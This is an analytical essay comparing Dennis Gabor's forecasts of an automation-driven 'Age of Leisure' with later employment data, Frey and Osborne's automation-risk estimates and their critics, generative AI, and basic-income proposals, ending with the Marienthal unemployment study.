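# Dennis Gabor's warnings about automation and thinking machines, compared with later debates

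## Gabor's argument that automation would bring an Age of Leisure

Dennis Gabor (1900–1979) was a Hungarian-born British engineer and physicist who invented holography. From 1959 until the early 1970s, he also warned the public about the technology that engineers like him were creating. He warned that automation would make most people's work unnecessary before they were ready to live without it, and that machines able to learn and to forecast events might gain power over the people who trusted them. Both subjects have since grown into large debates. Some economists estimate how many jobs computers could take over, some campaigners want the state to pay everyone an income, and some philosophers doubt that people could control a machine more capable than themselves.

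Gabor came to social questions late. According to the biographical entry *Gabor, Dennis*, he took a doctorate in electrical engineering in Berlin in 1927, lost his post at Siemens within weeks of Hitler's rise to power, and moved to England in 1934 to work for the British Thomson-Houston Company. He conceived holography there in 1947, as a way of recording light so that the record can reproduce a three-dimensional image. He joined Imperial College London in 1949 and held a personal chair there from 1958 until he retired in 1967. In 1968 he became a founding member of the Club of Rome, an international group that studies global problems. He won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1971, and in his *Banquet speech* (1971) he asked the next generation to make wise social institutions its first priority.

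Gabor first set out the leisure argument in his inaugural lecture at Imperial College, "Electronic Inventions and their Impact on Civilisation", on 3 March 1959. The monthly *Encounter* printed an abridged version in May 1960 under the title *Inventing the Future*. The catalogue of his papers, Imperial College Archives' *Dennis Gabor F.R.S*, lists a talk to the Cambridge Heretics in October 1960 and another, "Leisure in a Prosperous Society", eleven days later. His book, also called *Inventing the Future*, came out in 1963, after what he described as "a year of Saturdays". Quotations from the book here are taken from Veal's *The Elusive Leisure Society* (2009), a survey of almost a century of writing about leisure, which quotes the main passages from the 1964 edition.

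### Three dangers, and why the third was different

Gabor opens the book with three dangers to civilisation: nuclear war, overpopulation and the "Age of Leisure", by which he meant a society in which the work of a small minority can keep everyone in comfort. His argument that such a society is a danger has four premises.

1. Machines will reduce the necessary work until a small minority can do all of it and keep the majority "in idle luxury".
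2. Unless nuclear war comes first, this will be a reality "within one generation" in the Western countries and the USSR.
3. In the most industrialised countries, above all the United States, it would be a reality already if armaments, waste and unproductive working hours did not use up the labour that machines release.
4. People are "psychologically unprepared" for a life without necessary work.

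In "Utopia or Dystopia?", an address to engineers printed in The New Hungarian Quarterly (1967), Gabor explained how automation would leave work to a minority. He described the conveyor belt giving way to automatic machinery and then to the push-button factory. Repairing the machinery would remain skilled work until test sets could find each fault automatically and supply instructions that anyone could follow. Routine design would go next. Gabor pointed to Sketchpad, an early computer drawing program, and supposed that a person of medium intelligence could design a bridge with such a system if it had a good store of routines. That would leave work for the people who could design something completely new. He admitted that these changes were arriving more slowly than the mathematician Norbert Wiener had expected in 1950, but he blamed social resistance and saw no technical obstacle.

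So the working minority would be talented people, whose work is harder to share. A society can divide eight hours of packing or filing among several people much more easily than the invention of a control system.

Gabor ranked comfort with nuclear war as a danger because he believed people would "know what to do" if war or overpopulation struck, but not if they had plenty. His 1967 address gave a partial explanation: human beings spent thousands of years fighting a hostile nature and one another, so their instincts are suited to hardship. There was also no historical model to follow, since no society had yet combined luxury for all with work for a few. Gabor mentioned Samoa, Burma and Bali as small paradises where people worked little, but he thought people there were content with what they had.

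The solutions Gabor proposed differ in the same way. As the Caltech professor Joel N. Franklin summarises them in his review of *Inventing the Future*, fear of retaliation would prevent all-out war and birth control would slow population growth, but leisure called for a change of values, in which people learned to prize knowledge and beauty for their own sakes. Franklin admired the book but found Gabor complacent about the bomb. He asked which country the United States would retaliate against if a submarine of unknown origin left one in New York. The complaint is fair, and it bears on how Gabor ranked the three dangers. Knowing what to do in a nuclear war would save very few of the people in it. Gabor's contrast shows at most that people would be less prepared for leisure than for the other two dangers, not that leisure would harm them as much.

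### The same fall in hours can mean leisure or unemployment

Gabor wrote about leisure where many of his contemporaries would have written about lost jobs. The same machines can lead to either. Suppose a firm employs 100 people for 40 hours a week, or 4,000 hours in all, and new equipment lets it make the same goods in 3,000. It can dismiss 25 people and keep the other 75 on 40 hours, or it can keep all 100 on 30 hours each, which gives everyone ten more free hours a week. If the 25 who are dismissed find no other work, the result is technological unemployment, the loss of work that occurs when machines replace labour faster than new uses for labour appear.

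Whether workers welcome those ten hours depends on their pay. At the old hourly wage, a 30-hour week pays a quarter less. To keep weekly pay the same, the hourly wage has to rise by a third, which is also the rise in output per hour (4,000 divided by 3,000). The firm can therefore afford the raise if prices hold steady, the machines cost little and the owners take none of the gain. Those are large conditions, and they concern bargaining and ownership more than engineering.

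The firm, or another one, may instead find a use for the spare 1,000 hours, in which case people get more goods rather than unemployment or leisure. The philosopher Bertrand Russell noted in *In Praise of Idleness* that people usually spend what they earn and give employment by spending it. Customers who save money on a cheaper product will spend it on something else, which somebody has to make. Economists argue about whether the new demand appears quickly enough, and in work that the 25 can do.

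Gabor's "idle luxury" for a majority is the extreme form of the dismissal case, except that somebody pays the dismissed a comfortable income. Gabor does not specify in his four premises who would pay it. Shorter hours for all were a familiar alternative. The US Congress had considered a bill for a 30-hour week during the Depression, and Veal records that Russell thought four hours' work a day from everyone would meet all material needs. Margerison, who supported Gabor's analysis in a 1967 paper, wanted governments to shorten hours to spread the shrinking demand for labour, especially unskilled labour, fairly. But if Gabor was right that only the exceptionally able would remain useful, shorter hours would only postpone the problem.

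### What Keynes had already said

Gabor acknowledged that the idea was not new. He quoted the economist John Maynard Keynes, whose 1930 essay "Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren" predicted that income per head would grow about eightfold over the next hundred years. Keynes expected this growth to solve what he called the economic problem, the struggle for subsistence. He thought people would still want a little work, so he proposed sharing out what remained in three-hour shifts or a fifteen-hour week.

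The essay is less cheerful than readers often remember. In the passages that Veal quotes, Keynes wrote that no country and no people could look forward to the age of leisure and abundance "without dread", because people had trained for too long to strive and not to enjoy. He pointed to the rich of his own day, most of whom, he thought, had failed "disastrously" to make good use of their independent incomes.

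Gabor's fourth premise, then, is also Keynes's, and Keynes held it for much the same reason. In this report, an author anticipates a later one by making the same claim for the same reason, whether or not the later author knew of it. An author influences another if there is a documented effect on the other's work. Keynes both anticipated and influenced Gabor, who quotes his essay. In *The Threat of Leisure* (1926), George Cutten wrote that sudden leisure had found Americans unprepared, but he was alarmed by commercial amusement and the crime that he traced to idle youth. He therefore anticipated Gabor only partially at best, and there is no evidence of influence without a sign that Gabor had read him. The same definitions apply to Gabor and the writers who came after him, so a bare remark that machines will take jobs is not enough to establish either anticipation or influence.

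Keynes had made his forecast on the assumption of no important wars and no important increase in population. Gabor, writing after Hiroshima and during a population boom, treated war and population growth as dangers alongside leisure. He also replaced Keynes's widely shared fifteen-hour week with a working minority and an idle majority, and shortened the forecast from a century to a generation.

Keynes's figures do not support Gabor's date of the 1990s. Eightfold growth in a hundred years is about 2.1 per cent a year, which multiplies output by a little under 1.9 over a generation of thirty years. If people took the entire gain as free time rather than goods, a 40-hour week would fall to about 21 hours, or a little over half the workforce could do all the work. That would be an enormous change, but it would fall well short of a small minority keeping the rest in luxury. Reaching that point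 by the 1990s required either much faster progress or a large stock of labour that was already superfluous in 1963, and Gabor claimed that such a stock existed.

### The hidden surplus of labour

In the book Gabor called armaments, material waste and Parkinson's Law "defence mechanisms" by which society staves off the Age of Leisure. In *Parkinson's Law*, the historian C. Northcote Parkinson (1955) observed that "work expands so as to fill the time available for its completion", and applied the joke to civil servants, who make work for one another. Gabor applied it to the whole economy. By 1967 he had added the Moon race and the resistance of labour unions to the list, although he elsewhere called the space programme "the last collective folly of mankind".

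Gabor's evidence, in his address in The New Hungarian Quarterly, was American figures for 1947 to 1961. The number of production-line workers fell by 7 per cent while total production rose by 57 per cent. The labour force grew from 60 to 71 million, and the economy added 15 million office workers. On these numbers, output per production worker rose by 69 per cent, but output per member of the labour force rose by only about a third. Gabor thought the new office staff were unnecessary. As factories automated, he said, their offices grew until automation was barely profitable. Computers had also added jobs. American organisations had installed about 30,000 of them, dismissed a few thousand clerks and hired many more people to run the machines. The labour force was growing by 2.5 million a year when, according to the automation experts he cited, it could have been shrinking by a million.

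The figures fit a more ordinary explanation equally well. A country that produces half as much again has more to design, sell, deliver and account for. The economist Yale Brozen made the general point in Time's *The Cybernated Generation* that society uses however many people it has. The share of Americans who farmed had fallen from half to 7 per cent over the previous seventy years, and few people would call all the work that the former farmers' grandchildren did a defence mechanism. Gilbert Burck argued in *Fortune* in 1970 that the more time people save in making goods, the more they spend providing services, where productivity is hard to raise. To decide between Gabor and Burck, one has to know what the office workers produced as well as how many there were.

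Some observations could have counted against Gabor's argument. If much office work was padding, firms that cut it should have undersold their rivals without losing customers. If armaments were hiding a surplus of workers, those released by a cut in military spending should have stayed idle rather than found well-paid jobs elsewhere. Overtime is also hard to reconcile with his argument, because employers with more workers than they need have little reason to pay some of them for extra hours. In 1967 the economist John Kenneth Galbraith pointed out that real weekly earnings in American industry had nearly doubled in thirty years, but the average working week had hardly changed because more overtime had offset a shorter standard week.

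Gabor had a good reply available, much of it supplied by Galbraith. Galbraith thought that industry kept people at work by creating wants through advertising and planned obsolescence, and that without this pressure many would choose more free time. Gabor likewise complained that technology had moved on to "goods which they could be made to need". If that is right, a worker may be busy, well paid and profitable to the employer, and still be making things that nobody would have missed. But this is a judgement about which wants should count. It does not show that workers are idle, and people who disagree about the value of a new television set will find different amounts of hidden surplus in the same factory.

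Gabor himself was not sure how literally he meant the claim. "Take it as a metaphor or as a statement of fact," he wrote in the book, before saying that civilisation behaved as if it saw the Age of Leisure coming and disliked it. In 1967 he admitted that he did not understand in detail how Parkinson's Law worked and could see only its overall effects. The claim is harmless as a metaphor, but a metaphor cannot justify bringing a forecast forward by two generations. If the claim is meant as fact, it lacks a mechanism, because generals, union leaders and office managers all had their own reasons for their decisions, and Gabor did not show why the sum of those decisions should match the amount of labour that machines set free.

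He also did not say what would prove him wrong. He could take falling employment as a sign that the Age of Leisure was arriving, and steady employment as a sign that the defence mechanisms were working. In 1963 he had at least given a period of one generation within which the outcome could count against his prediction. Four years later, he asked how long the "Parkinsonian miracle" could last and answered that he "would not dare to set a limit to it".

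## Whether machines have removed the need for most workers

Gabor predicted that within one generation, which ended in about 1993, most people in Western countries would have no work that anybody needed them to do. By then, a larger share of Americans had jobs than in the late 1950s.

### Jobs and hours since Gabor wrote

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics measures the share of civilians aged 16 and over who have jobs. Between 1955 and 1958 this share ranged from 55.4 to 57.5 per cent. It was 62.8 per cent in 1990 and 61.5 per cent in 1992, when unemployment was high, according to the Bureau's *Employment status of the civilian noninstitutional population 16 years and over*. The number of people with jobs nearly doubled, from 62 million in 1955 to 119 million in 1990. The share has since fallen to 59.0 per cent, according to the Bureau's *59.0 percent of the population was employed in June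 2026* (2026), but the measure has no upper age limit, so it falls as the population ages.

Women account for much of the rise. In June 2026, 55.8 per cent of American women aged 20 and over had jobs, as did 66.5 per cent of men. In the 1950s the share was far lower for women and far higher for men. About a third of men now have no job, and many of them are students or pensioners. In one sense this is the Age of Leisure arriving late, since people have taken some of their free time before and after their working years. Gabor, however, expected people of working age to have nothing useful to do.

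Hours have fallen further in Europe than in America. The futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, whose 1967 book *The Year 2000* Veal summarises, put the working year of a more or less full-time American at 2,000 hours. They sketched one future in which it fell to 1,600 hours by 2000, and a "leisure-orientated" one with 1,100 hours spread over 147 working days. Voronoi's *Visualizing Annual Working Hours in OECD Countries* gives 1,791 hours per worker for the United States in 2021, 1,497 for the United Kingdom and 1,349 for Germany. The average German therefore worked about eleven 40-hour weeks less that year than the average American. By 2023 the German figure was about 1,343, the lowest of the 36 countries in *Hours worked*, another ranking based on OECD data. Part-time workers pull these averages down, so some of the difference comes from how many people work part-time rather than from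 a shorter week for everyone. Even so, most people of working age have jobs in Britain and Germany too, and Germany has come nearer to Keynes's shared-out work than to Gabor's idle majority.

Multiplying the share of adults with jobs by the annual hours per worker gives a rough measure of paid work per adult. For the United States around 1960, 57 per cent at 2,000 hours gives 1,140 hours. The recent figures, 59 per cent at 1,791 hours, give about 1,060. The actual fall was probably even smaller, because the 2,000 hours described people in more or less full-time work.

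### What became of the extra output

At the growth rate Keynes expected, a little over 2 per cent a year, people who wanted no more goods could have cut a 40-hour week roughly in half over thirty years. The working week this allows depends heavily on the growth rate, and equals 40 hours divided by the factor by which output per hour grows over the period.

| Annual growth in output per hour | Output per hour after 30 years | Week needed for the original output | Share of workers needed if they keep a 40-hour week |
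|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 1.56 times | 26 hours | 64% |
| 2% | 1.81 times | 22 hours | 55% |
| 3% | 2.43 times | 16 hours | 41% |
| 3.6% | 2.89 times | 14 hours | 35% |

These rates are close to those available to Americans in Gabor's time. An article in Commentary from the mid-1960s put productivity growth at 2 per cent a year from 1909 to 1947, about 3 per cent from 1947 to 1960, and 3.6 per cent from 1960 to 1963. Gabor published his book when the rate was at its highest. Anyone who extended that rate for a generation, and assumed that people would want no more goods, could conclude that a third of the workforce would be enough.

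Veal reports that American productivity grew by more than 3 per cent a year in the 1950s and 1960s, but by less than 1.5 per cent a year from 1970 to 2000. The slowdown explains only part of Gabor's error, because even 1.5 per cent growth would have allowed a 26-hour week by the 1990s, which Americans did not get.

The writer in Commentary calculated what would happen if sales failed to keep up with productivity. With 60 million people in the private labour force and productivity rising by 3.6 per cent, the economy needed 2.1 million new jobs a year to keep unemployment from growing, and another 1.5 million for young people starting work. The arithmetic is correct, but sales did keep up. In 1966 President Johnson's national commission on automation rejected the idea that the economy was on the verge of transformation. As The American Interest recounts, the commission found that the stubborn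 unemployment of the early 1960s had already ended. It surveyed the 36 largest industries and judged 16 of them unlikely to see any automation in the next ten years. Unemployment later fell to 3.4 per cent. The Vietnam War contributed substantially to that fall, and Gabor could have counted the war among his defence mechanisms. He could not have explained 1990 in the same way, because the military then took a smaller share of the American economy and a larger share of adults had jobs.

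Most of the extra output went into consumption. Kahn and Wiener noted that Americans had taken very little of their post-war productivity growth as free time, but expected this to change. A preference for goods over leisure is at most part of the explanation. Veal cites evidence that real wages and salaries in the United States did not grow between 1973 and 1990, and workers whose hourly pay is not rising can shorten their week only by living on less.

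People also found new things to do for one another. Two Oxford researchers, the economist Carl Benedikt Frey and the machine learning specialist Michael Osborne, point out in *Generative AI and the Future of Work* (2024) that most of the jobs Americans do today did not exist in 1940. Gabor might have called many of the new jobs padding, but employers kept paying for them through several recessions, when they had strong reason to cut costs.

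Gabor's forecast therefore depended on people no longer wanting more. In *The Mature Society* (1972), he asserted that the United States and similar countries had nearly reached saturation in economic goods. John Maddox (1972), in *Doomwatching in the leisure age*, a review of the book for *The Spectator*, thought this "probably quite wrong" and concluded that "the age of leisure is as far round the corner as ever." Average incomes had risen and the gap between rich and poor had narrowed, but Maddox suspected that the remaining differences were more visible and more galling to those who had less. Gabor also complained that wage demands left too little money for schools and other public services, but Maddox suspected that technology had delivered less than people expected. A country that is short of schools still has work to do, even if it has enough cars.

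One can still argue, as Galbraith did, that industry manufactured many of these wants, but a forecast of working hours depends on whether people stop buying, not whether they should. Maddox was right about whether they would. Gabor had by then lowered his own estimate of the problem. In 1963 he had expected a majority to be idle, but by Maddox's account the book is about finding jobs for nearly 30 per cent of the labour force who would otherwise have none.

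### How Frey and Osborne reached 47 per cent

Fear of automation revived after the 2008 financial crisis. In *The Future of Employment*, Frey and Osborne (2013) asked which American jobs computers and robots could take over now that machine learning let computers infer rules from examples, rather than needing programmers to write them.

1. They took 702 occupations from O\*NET, a database in which the US Department of Labor describes the tasks and skills of each occupation. Together these covered 138 million jobs, or 97 per cent of the total.
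2. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they labelled 70 occupations by hand. An occupation got a 1 if the best equipment of the day could do all of its tasks, given enough data, and a 0 if not. They labelled only the occupations they felt surest about.
3. They chose nine O\*NET variables to stand for "bottlenecks", the abilities that engineers found hardest to reproduce. Finger dexterity, manual dexterity and work in cramped spaces stood for perception and manipulation. Originality and knowledge of the fine arts stood for creativity. Social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion and caring for others stood for social intelligence.
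4. They trained a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples how to label new ones. From the nine variables it computes a score *f* for each occupation and turns the score into a probability, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶠ). A score of 0 gives 50 per cent, and a score of 0.85 gives 70 per cent.
5. They ran the classifier on all 702 occupations and added up the jobs. Occupations with a probability above 70 per cent held 47 per cent of US employment, or about 65 million jobs. Another 19 per cent of employment was in the middle band, and 33 per cent was in occupations below 30 per cent.

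Most workers in transport, office support and production were in the high-risk group, along with many in sales and services. Managers, teachers, health workers, engineers and scientists were mostly at low risk, as were the best-paid and best-educated workers in general.

Frey and Osborne tested the classifier by training it on half of the 70 labelled occupations and having it predict the labels of the other half. They did this 100 times with different halves. The classifier gave a randomly chosen occupation labelled 1 a higher score than a randomly chosen occupation labelled 0 about 89 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. This is a good result, but the test measured agreement with the researchers' own opinions. Nobody could check in 2013 whether those opinions were correct, so Frey and Osborne treated the labels as noisy measurements.

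"Risk" in this study meant that machines could technically do the whole job. Frey and Osborne wrote that they made "no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated". They left out wages, the price of equipment, the law and public resistance, any of which can keep a person in a job that a machine could do. Five years later, in *Automation and the future of work*, Osborne and Frey (2018) insisted that the study "wasn't even a prediction" and had not addressed pace. That is a fair description of the 47 per cent figure, but less fair of the surrounding pages, where they wrote that the high-risk jobs might go "perhaps over the next decade or two" and that readers could take the probabilities as a rough timeline. The deadline that newspapers reported therefore had a basis in the study.

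### Why another estimate came to 9 per cent

An occupation consists of many tasks, and two people with the same job title may do different ones. In *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016) made this their main objection to Frey and Osborne's estimates. Frey and Osborne gave bookkeeping clerks a 98 per cent probability of automation, but only 24 per cent of these clerks do their jobs with neither group work nor face-to-face contact. They gave retail salespeople a probability of 92 per cent, but only 4 per cent of them do their jobs with neither.

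Arntz and colleagues matched Frey and Osborne's automation probabilities to individual Americans in an international survey of adult skills, which asks people what they do at work. They estimated how the probability varied with each person's tasks and other characteristics, then used those estimates to predict a new probability for every worker. Only 9 per cent of American workers had a predicted probability of 70 per cent or higher. The average across 21 OECD countries was also 9 per cent, and the share ranged from 6 per cent in Korea to 12 per cent in Austria.

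The gap between 47 and 9 per cent makes the disagreement look larger than it is. Both figures are based on the same 70 labels. Frey and Osborne's classifier put most jobs near one extreme or the other, while Arntz and colleagues' method moved them towards the middle, and both studies counted only jobs with a probability of automation above 70 per cent. A job rated at 75 per cent in the first study and 65 per cent in the second would be counted only in the first, although the two ratings are close.

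In their reply, Osborne and Frey objected that the new model used sex, education and income as well as tasks. On such a model, a woman with a doctorate who drives a taxi has a safer job than a man who has driven one for decades, though a self-driving car would replace either. They also argued that firms redesign work to suit machines. Farm labourers' work in 1900 varied somewhat with soil and weather, but nearly all farms in rich countries still adopted tractors.

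Their point about redesign is the more important of the two. Shop assistants talk to customers all day, but a customer at a self-service till can buy the same groceries without the conversation. A list of what workers do now therefore tends to understate what machines can replace. Arntz and colleagues argue more convincingly that even a correct estimate of risk would not be a forecast of unemployment, because firms adopt machines slowly, workers move to other tasks, and new technology creates demand for labour elsewhere.

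### Gabor and Frey and Osborne made different forecasts

Gabor predicted that the total need for labour would collapse, whereas Frey and Osborne estimated that machines could do 47 per cent of existing American jobs. Either claim can be true without the other. Frey and Osborne defended their figure by noting that agriculture employed more than 40 per cent of American workers in 1900 and employs fewer than 2 per cent now. Someone who had estimated in 1900 that machines could do 40 per cent of all jobs would have been about right, but badly wrong to deduce that 40 per cent of people would be idle. The decline of farming is good evidence both that the 47 per cent estimate is not absurd and that Gabor was wrong.

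They also disagreed about which workers would still be needed. Gabor thought that only exceptionally able people would remain useful. Frey and Osborne's low-risk group included creative people, but also teachers, nurses and others whose work depends on understanding people, which does not require rare talent.

Gabor comes close to Frey and Osborne in one respect, because he too expected machines to move beyond the factory into skilled work such as routine design. But he had ready-made routines in mind, whereas their case rested on machines that learn from data. By the definition used here, he anticipated them in part, since he reached a similar conclusion for a different reason. There is no sign that he influenced them. They took their motive from Keynes, and they did not cite Gabor in 2013 or in their 2024 reappraisal.

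### After generative AI

Frey and Osborne wrote that reappraisal because chatbots and image generators had begun to do tasks that they had thought the bottlenecks protected from automation. In 2013 they had rated journalists, software engineers, scientists and art directors as safe. They now accepted that AI could write, draw and negotiate at a distance, and offered a new rule of thumb that AI can potentially do any task people can do remotely. They thought three kinds of work would remain hard to automate: work that depends on meeting people in person, truly original creation, and physical work where a mistake could kill someone.

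Frey and Osborne expected AI to affect pay and competition before it affected the number of jobs. In the experiments they cite, programmers with an AI assistant finished a task 56 per cent faster, and customer-service agents became 14 per cent more productive, with the least experienced gaining most. They compared this to satellite navigation, which made a taxi driver's knowledge of the streets less valuable. When Uber entered an American city, drivers' hourly earnings fell by about 10 per cent, but the number of jobs did not fall.

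They also wrongly suspected that language models were already close to their limits. In October 2025 Mazeika and colleagues introduced the Remote Labor Index, which measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. The best agent at the time did so on 2.5 per cent of projects, and newer models have since done far better. Because finishing projects is most of a freelancer's job, the index is a more direct test than a panel's opinion about a task list, at least for remote work. It also covers well-educated workers, whom Frey and Osborne had placed among the safest in 2013.

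Employment has not changed in a similar way. Fifty-nine per cent of American adults are in work, so there is no idle majority. A national total could hide large losses in a few occupations, or among people looking for their first job. It also lags behind the technology, because firms need time to reorganise around systems that could not do the work a year ago. When an agent completes some projects well and fails at others, the client still has to find out which ones it got wrong.

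Workers' share of American income has changed more visibly, declining since about 2000. Generative AI did not start this decline, which began two decades before it, and profits can grow faster than pay for many reasons. But Americans have so far kept their work while receiving a smaller share of the country's income, which is almost the reverse of Gabor's expectation that people would lose their work and live in comfort.

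## Income and purpose for people without work

Gabor expected the idle majority to live in comfort, so he worried less about their income than about how they would spend their time. The philosopher John Danaher, in *Will Life Be Worth Living in a World Without Work?* (2016), distinguishes distributive justice (who receives the gains from automated labour) from personal fulfilment (what people live for once they no longer have to work). A society can solve either problem without solving the other. Some people already have only an income or only a purpose, such as bored heirs and some unpaid carers.

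### Gabor's remedies

*Dennis Gabor*, a short biography from Optica, records that he wanted inventive people to work on "social inventions", new institutions or customs for dealing with the effects of technology. For the Age of Leisure, he began with education.

In *Inventing the Future*, Gabor considered the obvious pastimes and found them inadequate. Parents would enjoy more time with their children, but only until the children grew up. Do-it-yourself hobbies only "imitate work". He hoped that the West might learn from Eastern habits of contemplation, although he thought the two traditions mixed "as badly as oil and water". His ideal was "Mozartian man", a person who creates out of happiness rather than suffering. Veal reports that Gabor wanted schools to develop this spontaneous creativity in young people who would grow up in material comfort.

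Mozart is an awkward model. Gabor credited his music to an "innate rich and happy nature", which schools cannot teach. Mozart also wrote much of his music for commissions and paying audiences, so we can learn little from him about people who don't need to earn a living.

The sociologist David Riesman made the case for education before Gabor did. In a 1950s passage quoted in *A dream of ease* (Granter, 2008), he called the "sudden onrush of leisure" a version of technological unemployment, because people's schooling had not prepared them for it. The economist E. F. Schumacher rejected the premise. In *Small is Beautiful* (1973), he complained that experts were recommending "education for leisure" to rich countries because they wrongly believed that humanity had solved the problem of production.

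By 1972 Gabor wanted to keep people at work. *The Mature Society* describes a country with a constant population and a constant national product, which he hoped would be "classless, democratic, and uniformly rich". He feared that total security would "create unbearable boredom and bring out the worst in Irrational Man", according to Kirkus Reviews (1972). He therefore proposed to separate work from production and greatly enlarge the service sector, to employ the nearly 30 per cent of workers he thought surplus. Maddox adds that the plan required a great deal of retraining, and that Gabor wanted to move many tycoons and public officials into schools.

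The social philosopher André Gorz later attacked the general idea of replacing lost factory jobs with services. In the interview *A land of Cockayne?*, he said it would create an extremely unequal society. People buy services they could do themselves mainly when their own time is worth much more than that of the person they hire. Gorz preferred to share out the necessary work so that everyone worked three days a week or 30 weeks a year. His objection applies more to an economy of waiters and cleaners than to one of teachers, whom the state can pay well.

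### The charge of elitism

Gabor also wanted to select people by character. He proposed an "ethical quotient", a measure of moral quality to accompany the intelligence quotient, and suggested using social engineering to weed out troublemakers and "power addicts". He wanted schools modelled on the nineteenth-century British public school. The reviewer for Kirkus Reviews called the whole vision "as elitist as it is improbable". Maddox, who was more sympathetic to the book, dismissed the ethical quotient as "an Eysenckian nonsense", after the psychologist Hans Eysenck, a prominent advocate of intelligence testing.

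The proposal also has a practical flaw. Unlike a test of reasoning, which can have answers that are right whoever sets it, a test of ethics needs an authority to decide what counts as good. Anyone addicted to power would have a strong reason to capture that authority, or at least to learn the approved answers.

Gabor's critics could also cite his interview with Oltmans (1974), in *Die Grenzen des Wachstums. Pro und Contra*, where he said that politicians had to please voters who were usually at a lower intellectual level and sometimes had lower ethical principles. He named three reforms, on homosexuality, abortion and the death penalty, that a British Labour government had passed against majority opinion. These are good examples of politicians leading the public, but voters could remove those politicians at the next election more easily than they could remove an examiner who had decided which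 candidates were fit to stand.

The interview also reveals a problem with his hope that personal growth would replace economic growth. Gabor told Oltmans that specialists and intellectuals could gain wisdom and standing throughout their lives, but that the common man could not. He said a factory worker could hope only for a larger share of a larger economy. If he was right, ending economic growth would take away the worker's hope, and the substitute, personal growth, would mainly suit specialists and intellectuals.

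Gabor feared that rich societies would run out of challenges, yet he set aside the task of helping poor countries. Maddox thought this task was the better answer Gabor had overlooked, and asked whether there could ever have been a greater challenge.

### Whether Gabor wanted to pay people who did not work

Nothing in these accounts of his two books, or in his interview with Oltmans, shows Gabor endorsing an income without work, so he should not be counted among the early supporters of a basic income. He regarded "idle luxury" as a danger, and in 1972 he proposed providing work for the unemployed.

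His plan still needed funding. Suppose that 70 workers in every 100 produce all the goods and the other 30 move into new service jobs at the same wage. If customers do not pay for the new services, taxes have to cover 30 per cent of the total wage bill, as they would if the 30 stayed at home on full pay. The difference is that under Gabor's plan society receives services for its money and the 30 have work to do.

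Others who feared automation did ask for an income without work. In March 1964 the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution, a group of American academics, writers and activists, sent a memorandum to President Johnson. The three revolutions were in weapons, human rights and "cybernation", the combination of computers with self-regulating machines. The committee reasoned that an economy distributes most of its goods through wages, so when machines produce without workers, people lose the means to buy what the machines make. It asked the government to guarantee every individual and family an adequate income as a right.

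Two of the signatories developed the argument. Harrington (1965), in *Statues of Daedalus*, wrote that automation could now realise Aristotle's fantasy of tools that do their own work. The economist Robert Theobald edited a symposium that set out to "break the link between jobs and income" (quoted in Kirkus Reviews' *The Guaranteed Income*). Gabor started from much the same forecast as the committee, but he thought the urgent task was to replace work, rather than wages as the committee believed.

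The committee's forecast was wrong, as was Gabor's, but its remedy did not depend on the forecast. Johnson's commission on automation did not share it, yet saw poverty as reason enough to recommend public jobs for people who could not find work and to ask Congress to consider a minimum income.

### Three ways to secure an income

A universal basic income is a regular cash payment to every individual, without a means test or a work requirement. Under a negative income tax, which the economist Milton Friedman popularised in 1962, the state pays only people whose income is below a threshold, and pays them less as they earn more. Under a job guarantee, the state offers a paid job to anyone who wants one.

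In this example, a basic income pays each member of a childless couple $10,000 a year, and the state taxes all their earnings at 40 per cent. The negative income tax guarantees the couple $20,000 and withdraws 40 cents for each dollar they earn, so payments stop at $50,000, and a 40 per cent tax applies above that. The guaranteed job pays $25,000. The job guarantee also needs tax funding, which the table leaves out.

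| The couple's earnings from ordinary jobs | Basic income | Negative income tax | Job guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $20,000 | $20,000 | $25,000 if one takes a guaranteed job, $0 if neither does |
| $30,000, all earned by one partner | $38,000 | $38,000 | $30,000, or $55,000 if the other takes a guaranteed job |
| $60,000 | $56,000 | $56,000 | $60,000 |

The basic income and the negative income tax leave this couple with the same money. If the couple earns $60,000, the state pays them $20,000 and collects $24,000 under a basic income, while under a negative income tax it just collects $4,000. The basic income therefore looks far more expensive in a government budget, but it arrives before anyone has assessed the couple's earnings, and each partner receives a share in their own name. Gabor's 1972 plan is closest to the job guarantee, the only one of the three that pays nothing to a couple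 who do no work.

Supporters of a future with little work disagree about how much a basic income would achieve. Beckett (2018), in *Rekindling Lost Dreams of Leisure*, reports that some consider it essential for surviving automation, while others think the debate about it distracts from larger issues. Hutchinson (2005), in *If citizen's income is the answer, what is the question?*, welcomes such a payment but calls it only a palliative.

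Leaders of AI companies have since proposed ways to share the proceeds of automation. In May 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested to the news site Axios that companies might give the government perhaps 3 per cent of the revenue from each use of an AI model to redistribute. In July 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested giving everyone an equal allotment of AI output, which they could use, sell or pool.

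A 3 per cent levy on AI companies' revenue would not come close to paying for a basic income. Paying $1,000 a month to some 270 million American adults would cost about $3.2 trillion a year. For the levy to raise that much, AI companies would need annual revenue of about $108 trillion, more than three times the annual output of the American economy. If their revenue were $1 trillion, the levy would give each adult about $111 a year.

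A higher rate could close the shortfall, but it would not make the income secure. Workers can strike, and employers who need them have to bargain. People whose labour nobody needs lack that power and depend on governments and owners being willing to keep paying. Gabor complained to Oltmans that unions could blackmail a whole country. In his Age of Leisure, most people would have no jobs to strike from, which would end the blackmail but also remove their best means of defending their share. Pensioners can still protect their incomes by voting, but they can say that they paid in, and the workers who support them expect the same treatment later. Neither would be true of a permanent class of people who had never worked.

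### Whether people without work decay

The classic evidence for Gabor's fear comes from Marienthal, an Austrian village whose textile factory closed in 1929–30. Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel published their study of the village in 1933. About three-quarters of its 478 families had come to depend on unemployment relief. The villagers did less even though they had unlimited free time. Library loans fell by almost half between 1929 and 1931, although the library had stopped charging. The researchers timed people on the main street and found that men walked more slowly and stopped more often than women. Many men could name only a few events when asked to account for their day. The women had lost factory jobs too, but they still had households to run.

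The villagers were also very poor. The researchers sorted families by attitude and compared their monthly incomes, adjusted for family size. Families they called unbroken had about 34 schillings per adult, and those they called apathetic had about 19. Relief ran out in stages, and officials could stop it if someone earned a little from casual work. Because the villagers lost their work, income and prospects together, we can't tell from Marienthal how much of the damage idleness would do to people who were financially comfortable.

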